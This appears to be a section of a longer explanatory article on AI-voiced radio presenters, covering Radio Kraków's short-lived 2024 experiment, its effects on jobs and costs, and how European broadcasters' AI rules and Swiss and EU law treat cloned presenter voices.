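OFF Radio Kraków is a small online and digital channel of Radio Kraków, a regional public broadcaster. According to a statement by Radio Kraków's editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit (*Oświadczenie Redaktora Naczelnego Radia Kraków*), the channel had mostly played automated music since 2015, with a two-hour live slot and some weekly music programmes. Outside contributors presented most of the weekly programmes. Pulit wrote that a review in early 2024 found that the channel had almost no listeners and largely duplicated the broadcaster's other channels. Radio Kraków ended the contributors' contracts at the end of August.

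On Tuesday 22 October the channel returned, and Radio Kraków called it Poland's "first radio station created almost entirely by artificial intelligence". Notes from Poland's *Controversy after Polish radio station replaces human presenters with AI* (2024) describes its three invented presenters, whom the station called model representatives of Generation Z. Emi was a 20-year-old journalism student interested in pop culture. Kuba, 22, studied acoustic engineering. Alex covered identity, queer culture and the media's influence on society.

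Each character presented two hours every weekday and a weekly music show, so together they filled more than 30 hours a week. Most of that was music, and Pulit said the voices made only short appearances. He said one listener had complained of waiting a long time to hear any AI.

Radio Kraków's production method was similar to Couleur 3's. According to the station, journalists wrote the texts with AI tools and checked them before software turned them into speech. As with Couleur 3, the publicity made AI sound more independent than it was. In Radio Kraków's *Redaktor naczelny Radia Kraków nie zamierzam nikogo zastępować sztuczną inteligencją*, an interview on launch day, Pulit insisted that living people still made the programme and that AI's share was very modest, but the claim that AI made "almost" everything had already spread.

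The channel also broadcast an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel laureate who died in 2012. The staff wrote the questions and used AI to generate answers she might have given, and a synthetic voice imitated hers. Michał Rusinek, who heads her foundation, read the text in advance, asked for changes and approved it. One listener complained online that nothing indicated that the voice was AI or that the words were not Szymborska's. Pulit said the station labelled its AI material. But he admitted in the launch-day interview that another newsroom had thought there were too few labels, and he promised to add more.

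### The protest and the end of the experiment

Mateusz Demski, one of the former contributors, published an open letter on the day of the launch. He had joined the channel in February 2022 and had interviewed Ukrainians fleeing the war, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*. He called the relaunch a dangerous precedent and protested against "the replacement of employees with artificial intelligence". He found the decision especially shocking because the broadcaster is publicly funded.

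His petition had about 8,200 signatures that Tuesday and more than 15,000 by Wednesday morning. It had passed 23,000 by the following Monday, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry*. That was a lot of attention for a channel with almost no listeners. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, said he had read Demski's account and called for legislation.

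Pulit's defence depended on the distinction between employees and contractors, which did little to calm people. The statement on Radio Kraków's website says that no employee or contributor lost work because of AI. Another version of the statement, *Oświadczenie Redaktora Naczelnego Radia Kraków*, hosted by the broadcaster TVN24, says that the channel had dismissed no employees. This was true only because the people who lost their programmes were contractors. In both versions, he denied that they lost them because of AI.

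Pulit ended the experiment on Monday 28 October, six days after the launch. In *Czego dowiedzieliśmy się o AI i nas samych*, he wrote that he had allowed three months at most, but that after a week the station had gathered so many observations that there was no point in continuing. Brussels Signal's *Polish radio station U-turns on AI journalists replacing live presenters* (2024) accused him of not mentioning the shortened schedule, but his statement does.

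The decision also cancelled an interview with an imitation of Józef Piłsudski, the statesman who died in 1935. It was planned for 11 November, Poland's Independence Day, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024).

Pulit called the project a success because it had started a debate. Multone used a similar measure for Couleur 3. The measure is weak in both cases because it counts even a protest as a success. Pulit also complained of "post-truth mechanisms" and said critics had relied on false reports. He would have been more convincing if he had acknowledged that about a dozen people really had lost their programmes a few weeks earlier.

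### Did AI replace the contributors?

The timing supports Demski, since the contracts ended in August and three synthetic presenters took over the channel in October. Each presenter also had a weekly music show, the kind of work some of the contributors had done.

Pulit's account is plausible too. He said the station thought of using AI only while it was looking for a new format for listeners aged 18 to 26. A manager may cut a channel's programmes because it has almost no audience, whether or not AI is available, and OFF had relied on automated music for nine years. But Pulit did not publish the audience figures or any document showing when the planning for AI began. An email discussing AI presenters would badly damage his case if it dated from before August, but would support it if it dated from September.

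Most likely, the contributors would have lost their programmes anyway, and AI then filled airtime that the station might otherwise have filled with music or new people. This would still matter to presenters, because AI can reduce the work available without causing any dismissals. A station can end contracts for other reasons and then use AI instead of hiring replacements.

On launch day Pulit promised that people would return to the channel, including young journalists learning the trade. In his closing statement six days later, he announced only a return to a mainly music format.

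Politics made the dispute harder to settle. Radio World's *Polish Station Halts AI DJ Experiment* explains that Radio Kraków and Poland's other regional broadcasters had spent most of 2024 in court-ordered liquidation, amid a struggle over the public media. Pulit was both liquidator and editor-in-chief. One member of parliament asked whether the experiment was part of a wider plan for public radio, and another sent the government a formal question.

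The reply on behalf of the culture minister, Hanna Wróblewska, came in December 2024, two months after the protest had stopped the programme. Her ministry had not asked the station for an explanation, because Polish law makes broadcasters responsible for their own programmes and prevents the minister from giving a liquidator orders about them. Only the national broadcasting council can penalise a station that breaks broadcasting law. The ministry added that the law might need to change because of AI.

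### What happens to presenters' jobs

Multone told the Reuters Institute in 2024 that most stations can use AI for many tasks "but not for being on air", and that the last step should be a human speaking into a microphone. Radio France has a similar rule, which also protects the voices of guests.

Multone's first reason was that people can still sense whether a presenter is human, but that may not last. Thy presented for six months before journalists revealed that the voice was synthetic, so some listeners evidently could not tell or did not care. His other reason was that listeners want human company, but someone deceived into thinking Thy is a person may feel they have it. So the preference for humans protects presenters' jobs only if listeners know which voices are human.

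Carey came to a similar view after his own experiment. He says in Radio Ink's *Futuri’s Rebuttal To Carey A.I. Mishap* that he broke a basic rule of radio, because stations still make money when "people like the personality of the DJs". The head of Futuri, which sells AI presenters, published a reply defending the technology.

The Yle producer would divide the work differently. He thought an anonymous AI voice could work well for news and weather, which he said need no emotional depth, while audiences still prefer familiar people for entertainment. This division would protect star presenters better than beginners, who often start with short bulletins.

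Small stations have the best case for AI presenting, because a synthetic presenter takes nobody's job at a station that could never afford a human one. The Swiss local news site soaktuell.ch, which started its own web radio in June 2026, writes in *Wie kleine Gratis-Online-Medien mit Webradios die Schweizer Medienwelt aufrütteln* (2026) that AI handles sound engineering and helps with news and weather scripts, with hardly any extra staff costs. The site says this leaves its editors free for local reporting. The article also advertises the radio, and it does not list presenting among AI's tasks.

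The main objection to this argument is that AI can lead to job losses at a competitor without replacing anyone at the station that uses it. The same article promotes the site's affordable advertising rates and reports that all eight of the station's advertising slots have sold every month. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to a station with human presenters.

It is also unclear how much a station saves. In The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Coombes estimated that a casual presenter would have cost about 35,000 Australian dollars a year for the 1,040 hours of Thy's shift, or roughly 34 dollars an hour. She suspected that ARN's contract with ElevenLabs cost about the same, and a person still had to type every sentence and load the audio into the playout system.

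Suppose she is right about the contract, and the typing and loading take one hour per four-hour shift at the presenter's rate. This adds 8,750 dollars a year and brings the total for AI to 43,750, more than the human presenter. But if several stations share the same voice and links, the calculation changes:

| Stations sharing the show | AI cost per station | Cost of a separate presenter at each station |
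|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,750 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 21,875 | 35,000 |
| 5 | 8,750 | 35,000 |

A human presenter can also record one show for five stations, and radio groups did this long before AI. AI makes it possible to generate a separate version for each town, with its own weather and place names, at little extra cost. On these figures, presenters at large groups have more to fear from AI than a presenter at a single independent station.

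Ilaya Zeyrek of Radio 3FACH in Lucerne argued that radio is one of the most personal media and that AI fails at being personal. Somera Boesch of CH Media, which owns many regional Swiss stations, called its presenters' closeness and credibility indispensable, although the company already used AI to prepare programmes and produce commercials. In Australia, the presenter and voice artist Teresa Lim said Thy had deceived listeners. Thy was also the only Asian presenter on ARN's major stations, and Lim called using an AI voice in that position "tokenistic and exploitative", given how few Asian women work in Australian broadcasting.

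Greg Marston, a British voice artist and former presenter, opposes AI only when it is used to replace people. In RadioToday's *Views from the studio… Artificial voices in a human world* (2026), he wrote that this happens every day all over the world. He said software is starting to take over station idents and short news and weather bulletins, but he gave no employment figures. Individual cases, such as about a dozen contributors in Kraków and one shift in Sydney, are too small to show what is happening to the profession. A useful count would also have to separate jobs lost to AI from those lost to shared programmes and falling advertising income.

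The Thy affair led to a disclosure rule in Australia, but a weaker one than voice actors wanted. ACMA, the country's media regulator, announced in *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) that from 1 July 2026 commercial stations must tell audiences when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or news broadcast. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that the rule does not cover advertisements, weather and traffic reports, or streaming. Simon Kennedy, the president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, said this was "not close to good enough". Much of his members' work is in advertising, where a station can still replace a human voice without telling anyone.

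## Would broadcasters' current rules allow it?

On 9 May 2023, twelve days after the broadcast, RTS's management board approved rules on AI in editorial content. The *Charte concernant l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans la production de contenus éditoriaux* rules out cloned voices and video avatars except in strictly internal experiments. RTS may also put a clone on air in exceptional cases, but only to raise questions and encourage reflection about the subject, and it must clearly tell the audience.

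The exception closely matches the Couleur 3 day and may have been written with it in mind, but the charter does not mention Couleur 3, and no source found links the two. That September, impressum (2023), the Swiss journalists' association, cited the charter only as one of several that media and professional organisations had drawn up. Multone came closest to making the link when he told the Reuters Institute in 2024 that the station had helped create guidelines in the year after the broadcast, but he did not say that the broadcast had prompted them.

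Twelve days is very little time for a public broadcaster to draft and approve a charter, so RTS probably started it before 27 April. The experiment could still have influenced the clause on cloning. Earlier drafts, if RTS kept them, would show whether it added the exception after the broadcast.

RTS said it was cautious because it needs public trust as the line between real and artificial blurs, and because a clone could confuse or deceive people. It also wrote that it did not use AI to make fully automated content, and that AI should support creative work, not replace it. A day on which chatbots wrote the presenters' lines fits poorly with that principle, even as a one-off. Staff did read the scripts before broadcast, which met another of the charter's conditions, that humans supervise every text.

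### From the charter to the 2026 regulations

In January 2024, SRG SSR's *Principes IA nationaux SSR* (2024) set basic rules for the whole corporation. Under these rules, people remain responsible for what AI produces, and SRG SSR always labels content generated mainly by AI. The principles do not cover cloning and left the details of labelling to the editorial guidelines of units such as RTS, so the charter's cloning clause presumably still applied to Couleur 3.

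SRG SSR then replaced the regional rules with a single text. According to the French version of the AI regulations, management issued them on 21 April 2026 and they took effect on 1 June. They repealed the national principles and the existing regional guidelines on 31 May. The repeal clause does not name the RTS charter, but it almost certainly covers it as a regional charter on the use of AI. SRG SSR's *Using artificial intelligence* describes the new standards as binding for all areas of the company.

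In September 2026 SRG SSR published English and French texts that are more detailed than its earlier translations. The table compares the earlier English text with the September one.

| Subject | Earlier English text | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on cloned voices | Only the general rule that synthetic voices need a label | Required in editorial content; in satire, only outside the original format |
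| Labels on AI-generated music | No rule | Required if the music is identifiable as AI-generated |
| AI music supplied by artists or music companies | Must meet SRG SSR's legal requirements | Must meet its quality criteria |
| Labels on AI jingles and trailers | No rule | Required |

Most of these rules probably only look new. The German text that SRG SSR had online on 1 June already contained the longer clauses on clones and music, so the September translations seem to have been updated to match it.

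The German, French and Italian texts all exempt jingles from labelling. The English version does not, but this is probably a mistranslation, as the same line refers to "KI-generated" elements, with the German abbreviation for AI left in. The regulations don't specify which language prevails, though staff at Couleur 3 would presumably use the French text. SRG SSR must review the regulations at least every six months, which gives it a chance to correct the line.

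### The 2023 day under the 2026 text

If Couleur 3 repeated the programme today, most of it would probably be allowed, but some parts would depend on how SRG SSR interprets the wording of its rules.

| Part of the day | Main clauses | Verdict | Unclear point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones of five presenters | 3.2.2 | Probably allowed | Whether 13 hours of ordinary shows count as editorial content about AI |
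| Announcements | 2.3.1 | Allowed if they began at 6 a.m., a breach if they began at noon | How often a station must repeat a label |
| News from 2070 | 2.1.1 and 2.1.2 | Allowed, if kept apart from real news | How far apart the two must be |
| Songs made with AI | 3.2.5 | Probably allowed, with a label | When a special programme becomes normal music rotation |
| Chatbot scripts | 2.2 and 3.1.1 | Probably allowed, because staff read them first | Whether "support tasks" include writing a whole script |
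| Voice recordings sent to Respeecher | 1.4 and 2.4 | Allowed only after approval | Whether SRG SSR would approve the company |

### Cloned voices

Clause 3.2.2 prohibits cloning a real person's voice, with exceptions for satire and editorial content about AI. Its examples of prohibited uses include giving a chatbot a television presenter's voice, so the ban covers SRG SSR's own staff.

The Couleur 3 day has a good claim to the exception for content about AI. The station held it to start a discussion about AI, invited listeners to comment and planned a programme about the results. But Multone also said the station broadcast all its usual shows. A clone that introduces a song on an ordinary morning show is part of a programme about AI only if the whole day counts as one programme.

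This is harder to judge because the language versions of SRG SSR's rules differ. The English version exempts "topics related to AI", which could easily include a themed day. The German exempts a "Beitrag" about AI, which in radio normally means a single item of a few minutes. The French refers to "textes rédactionnels", or editorial texts, a term that doesn't fit radio programmes well.

The satire exception would cover the comedy sketches and perhaps the 2070 news, but probably not every link between songs. The station could call the whole day a parody of automated radio, but that would be hard to reconcile with Multone's explanation that he wanted to find out what the software could do.

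The 2023 charter suited the experiment better because its exception depended on the reason for using a clone, whereas the 2026 exceptions depend on the kind of content. But the clause sets no time limit, and it would be strange to allow a five-minute report with a cloned presenter but forbid a day devoted to the same question. The best reading is that SRG SSR could allow the day if the station presented it as a programme about AI from the start. The station head should confirm this before paying for five clones.

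Clause 3.2.2 also does not require the station to get consent from the person whose voice it clones. Clause 1.4 still requires staff to comply with privacy and data protection law, so Couleur 3 would need its presenters' agreement anyway. An explicit sentence about consent would make it easier for an employee to refuse.

### Labels

Clause 2.3.1 requires a label on synthetic voices. Satire with cloned voices is exempt in its original format, but a clip of the same sketch on social media needs a label. Under these rules, the jokes might have been exempt on air in 2023, but the rest of the clones' speech would have needed a label.

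The station would mostly have met this requirement if reminders ran every 20 minutes from the morning, as Keaten reported, but the morning's broadcasts would have broken it if the first announcement came at noon, as Multone recalled. Waiting to see how listeners react would not justify the delay, because clause 2.1 forbids uses of AI that leave doubt about whether content is authentic. The reminder's wording would also be a problem, because it left listeners to work out what was real, whereas the regulations expect SRG SSR to make that clear.

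Under clause 3.2.1 of the regulations, a station that cannot label a synthetic voice properly without spoiling the programme or making it unclear should look for a solution without AI. This is stricter than a fixed interval between labels, which the regulations do not set. The clause gives short news items as an example, and much of what presenters do on a music station is just as short.

A station could deal with this by having each clone introduce itself, for instance as "Anna's clone". If each introduction takes two seconds, the 390 links estimated earlier for the scripts would add 13 minutes of labels to the day, equal to a tenth of the 130 minutes of speech. This would be repetitive, but anyone who heard a link from its beginning would hear the label.

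The scripts themselves would not need a label. Clause 2.3.1 exempts text that has passed normal editorial checks, although it seems intended more for written articles than for radio scripts. Multone set a higher standard in 2024, when he said the station has to tell its audience about AI in anything they can listen to.

### News from 2070

Clause 2.1.2 allows satire and fiction that people can clearly recognise as such. The 2070 flashes meet this condition, except possibly the underwater restaurant item if someone heard it without the others.

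The placement of the flashes is more of a problem. The English text bars such material only from factual reporting, while the French, German and Italian texts also bar it from the immediate surroundings of factual reporting. It is uncertain whether Couleur 3 also broadcast real bulletins at the top of the hour. If it did, airing flashes about spaceships over Geneva right next to them would comply with the English text but break the other three. Moving the flashes to half past the hour would remove most of the risk.

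Clause 2.1.1 bans synthetic audio that people could mistake for a real recording of a person or an event. Read literally, this would ban every convincing clone, including those that clause 3.2.2 allows. The two clauses are consistent only if a clear label is enough to prevent the mistake. Listeners who hear a comic news flash in a familiar presenter's voice can tell from the absurd content that the event is invented, but they need a label to know that the presenter never spoke the words.

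### Songs and scripts

Under clause 3.2.5, SRG SSR does not create AI songs for its normal music rotation, because there is already enough suitable music on the market and the music industry has not settled the copyright questions. Staff may still generate songs for satire or for editorial purposes, such as a programme about AI music.

Couleur 3's new tracks probably fit this exception, since the station made them for a single day about AI. The exception would not cover adding the best ones to the playlist the following week. If a song's AI singing voice imitated a real singer, the song would also have to comply with the cloning clause.

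The rules are more relaxed about music made outside SRG SSR. Stations may play songs that an artist or music company made partly or entirely with AI, if the songs meet SRG SSR's quality criteria. SRG SSR does not promise to detect such songs, because this is not always technically possible. It could therefore play an AI song unknowingly and without a label, even though it would not generate a similar one for its own playlist. The audio clauses do not forbid letting software choose existing recordings, as Couleur 3 did in the afternoon.

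The rules could be read as either allowing or forbidding scripts written by a chatbot. Clause 3.1.1 permits AI for a list of "support tasks". The English list includes editing and rewriting, while the French one has "rédaction", which can also mean writing the text in the first place. Writing a whole script goes beyond support in the ordinary sense. But clause 2.2 makes human review the main safeguard, and Multone said his staff had read everything.

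### Approval before the first test

SRG SSR's current rules might make the three months of preparation harder to do than the broadcast. The broadcaster encourages experiments with AI in closed, controlled environments, but high-risk experiments need permission from Data & AI Business, the department in charge of the regulations. Staff may use unapproved tools only with public data.

Couleur 3 tested around ten AI products in 2023. Today its staff could ask an unapproved chatbot for jokes about Geneva, but they could not give it unpublished scripts or raw recordings. Respeecher would have to go through SRG SSR's procurement process and a data protection assessment before it received any voices. The regulations treat a voice as personal data, so the fact that the presenters' old programmes are already public would make little difference.

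For tests that involve interaction with the public, the station must also assess the risks beforehand, label the test as such, strengthen data protection and analyse the results critically. The examples are chatbots and other conversational systems. A broadcast that asks listeners for WhatsApp messages is a borderline case, since the software does not answer them. If these conditions had applied in 2023, the duty to analyse the results might have led the station to count the messages properly.

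SRG SSR also requires every use of AI to have a clear purpose beyond using AI. A day held partly to see what the software could do comes close to breaking this rule, but informing a public debate is a reasonable purpose for a public broadcaster.

### Stricter rules in France

Radio France's annex on synthetic voices is dated 20 April 2026, one day before SRG SSR issued its regulations. It prohibits synthetic voices that could replace the vocal identity of its journalists, producers, presenters or guests. Couleur 3 set out to replace its presenters for a day, so the annex would almost certainly prohibit the experiment.

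The annex has no exception for satire or for programmes about AI. Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) banned generating content from scratch but made an exception for educational content about AI under human supervision. A short demonstration of a clone in a programme about disinformation might still be possible under that exception, but where the two documents conflict, the newer and more specific one probably applies.

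Radio France does allow staff to explore synthetic audio when this is necessary to maintain its public service and the usual means have reached their limits. It assesses each use separately, requires a contract with anyone whose voice it clones, and tells the public if it puts a tool into service. The committee that oversees the honesty and independence of its programmes has an advisory role. The annex gives no example of the usual means reaching their limits. A technical failure would be an easy case, but a strike would be very hard to judge because using cloned voices to keep the service running would weaken the strike.

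France Médias Monde, the public group that runs the international broadcasters RFI and France 24, has gone further. Its *Guide des bonnes pratiques de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans l’activité éditoriale* (2023), last revised in December 2025, forbids using AI to recreate the voice or appearance of journalists and well-known people under any circumstances. For now, the group also bans synthetic voices in dubbing, but it allows their use to read text aloud for people with impaired vision.

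| | RTS, 2023 | SRG SSR, 2026 | Radio France, 2026 | France Médias Monde, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones of presenters on air | Exceptionally, to encourage reflection | In satire and content about AI | Not if they could replace the presenter | Never |
| Synthetic voices for reading text aloud | No specific rule | Yes, with a label | Yes, for accessibility | Yes, for people with impaired vision |
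| The Couleur 3 day | Allowed, if clearly announced | Probably allowed, if labelled from the start | Almost certainly not | No |

France Médias Monde is also stricter about scripts. It labels texts written mostly by AI, even if an editor has approved them. Where a written label is impossible, the presenter has to mention the use of AI in the introduction. The chatbots' scripts would therefore have needed an announcement even if the five presenters had read them in person.

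The two groups also differ on how to protect anonymous sources. SRG SSR lets its staff replace a source's voice with a synthetic one. France Médias Monde does not consider any AI tool reliable enough for this yet, so its journalists read out the testimony and delete the original voice.

### Should public broadcasters clone voices at all?

Radio listeners cannot see who is speaking, so they rely on the voice. If a station sometimes uses clones of its presenters, even if it labels them, people who miss the label may start to wonder whether the voices on other days are real. Listeners often doubted real voices in experiments by Lavan and colleagues and by Müller and Choong, which gives this worry some support, but neither team tested whether a broadcaster's own clones damage trust in that broadcaster.

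A near-ban also helps when somebody outside the station makes a fake. A broadcaster that never clones its presenters can say at once that a suspicious clip is not its work, without first checking whether a colleague made it under an exception, such as one for comedy programmes. But the ban does not prevent the fake, and it helps only if the public knows about it and believes the broadcaster follows it.

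Accessibility, the usual argument against such bans, is a good reason to allow synthetic speech but a weak one to allow clones. Software can read an article to someone who cannot see the screen, or describe the action in a film, when no human reader is available. Any pleasant and intelligible voice is enough for this.

Translation is a better argument for cloning. SRG SSR, which serves a country with four national languages, allows dubbing in a synthetic voice but not in a copy of the speaker's own, so viewers lose some of the person's character. France Médias Monde works in French and 20 other languages, and its ban on synthetic dubbing may mean that small language teams leave some material untranslated. But a mistranslation in a politician's own voice sounds like something the politician really said, while an unfamiliar voice reminds the audience that they are hearing a translation.

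Broadcasters rarely need a cloned voice to keep a service running. If a newsreader is ill, a colleague or a labelled standard synthetic voice can read the bulletin, and listeners go without the usual voice for a day.

The strongest case for an additional exception is a presenter who loses her voice to illness and wants to keep working by using a clone of it. She would consent, and listeners would be less misled than by a clone that spoke without her involvement. SRG SSR's rules make no exception for her, but they do allow avatars for accessibility, so the company has already accepted a similar argument for artificial images of people. A ban on replacing presenters, with an exception for people who need their own clone to speak, would protect trust with less harm than the present rules.

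### What the law requires

Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code protects a person's personality, which in Swiss legal practice includes the voice. Someone whose voice a station clones without permission can ask a court to stop it. The station must then show consent, an overriding private or public interest, or a basis in law. For Couleur 3, the five presenters' consent would have settled most of this. SRG SSR's exception for satire does not bind a court, so a politician could still sue if a comedy show cloned their voice. The judges would then have to weigh the politician's interests against the programme's.

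Switzerland has no special law on deepfakes, which are AI-made sounds or images that imitate real people or events. On 6 May 2025 the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, voted 111 to 70 against a motion for one from Raphaël Mahaim of the Green Party, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland rejects deepfake regulation*. Mahaim wanted compulsory labels but also room for satire, criticism and art, according to datenrecht.ch. The communications minister, Albert Rösti, replied that civil and criminal law already covered deepfakes, Swissinfo reported.

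Rösti's argument is stronger for people whose voices are cloned than for the audience. The five presenters have no complaint under Article 28 because they agreed to their clones, but any listeners who mistook the clones for them have no obvious claim either. Mahaim's labels would have helped those listeners.

The same chamber took a firmer line on sexualised deepfakes in June 2026. It called for a law requiring AI providers to stop their models from generating them, and for a body to check that they do, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). Such a law would not affect cloned radio presenters.

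The government is preparing a broader AI bill that might add legal rules for broadcasters. It would put the Council of Europe's AI convention into Swiss law, with rules on transparency, data protection and supervision. The Federal Office of Communications, OFCOM, has scheduled the public consultation for spring 2027, while a page of the Swiss Federal Chancellery still gives the end of 2026. Parliament can debate the bill only after the consultation, so broadcasters will depend on their own rules for some time. Swiss media groups have also agreed on a code for AI in journalism that covers transparency and complaints, according to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*.

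Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including an audio one, to disclose that the content is artificial. For obviously satirical, fictional or creative works, the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil the work. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of AI systems more time to meet a separate duty in the same article, which requires them to mark their output in a machine-readable way.

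People must receive the information by the time they first encounter the content. A first announcement at noon would come too late for the breakfast audience. On a strict reading, even reminders every 20 minutes would come too late for someone who tuned in just after one of them.

Switzerland is not in the EU, but the Act can apply to organisations outside the EU when people in the EU use their AI systems' output. People in neighbouring France can listen to Couleur 3 online. It is unclear whether this brings a station aimed at French-speaking Switzerland under the Act, so a station repeating the experiment would be wise to label every clone as if the Act applied.

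### Transcription and tagging

By 2024 Couleur 3 was using AI for work that raises few of these questions. Multone told the Reuters Institute that AI helped with live transcription and with tagging programmes with keywords so that people can find them. He said the station used it to work faster and to do things it otherwise had no time for, and that a human checked everything the AI produced.

Nobody can fully check a live transcript before it appears, so for that task he may have meant supervision or later correction. The 2026 regulations make a similar allowance for automatic live subtitles. Stations must tell viewers that software produces them, and a person must stay involved in news programmes until the software matches the near-perfect quality of a human subtitler. Tagging is easier because staff can correct a wrong keyword at any time, and SRG SSR permits it as long as the editorial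 meaning does not change.

Multone also wanted to use AI to distribute programmes. He gave the example of a listener who likes only politics and hip hop, who would receive a feed of everything the station makes on those subjects. In 2024 the station was working on the idea but was not ready to offer it.
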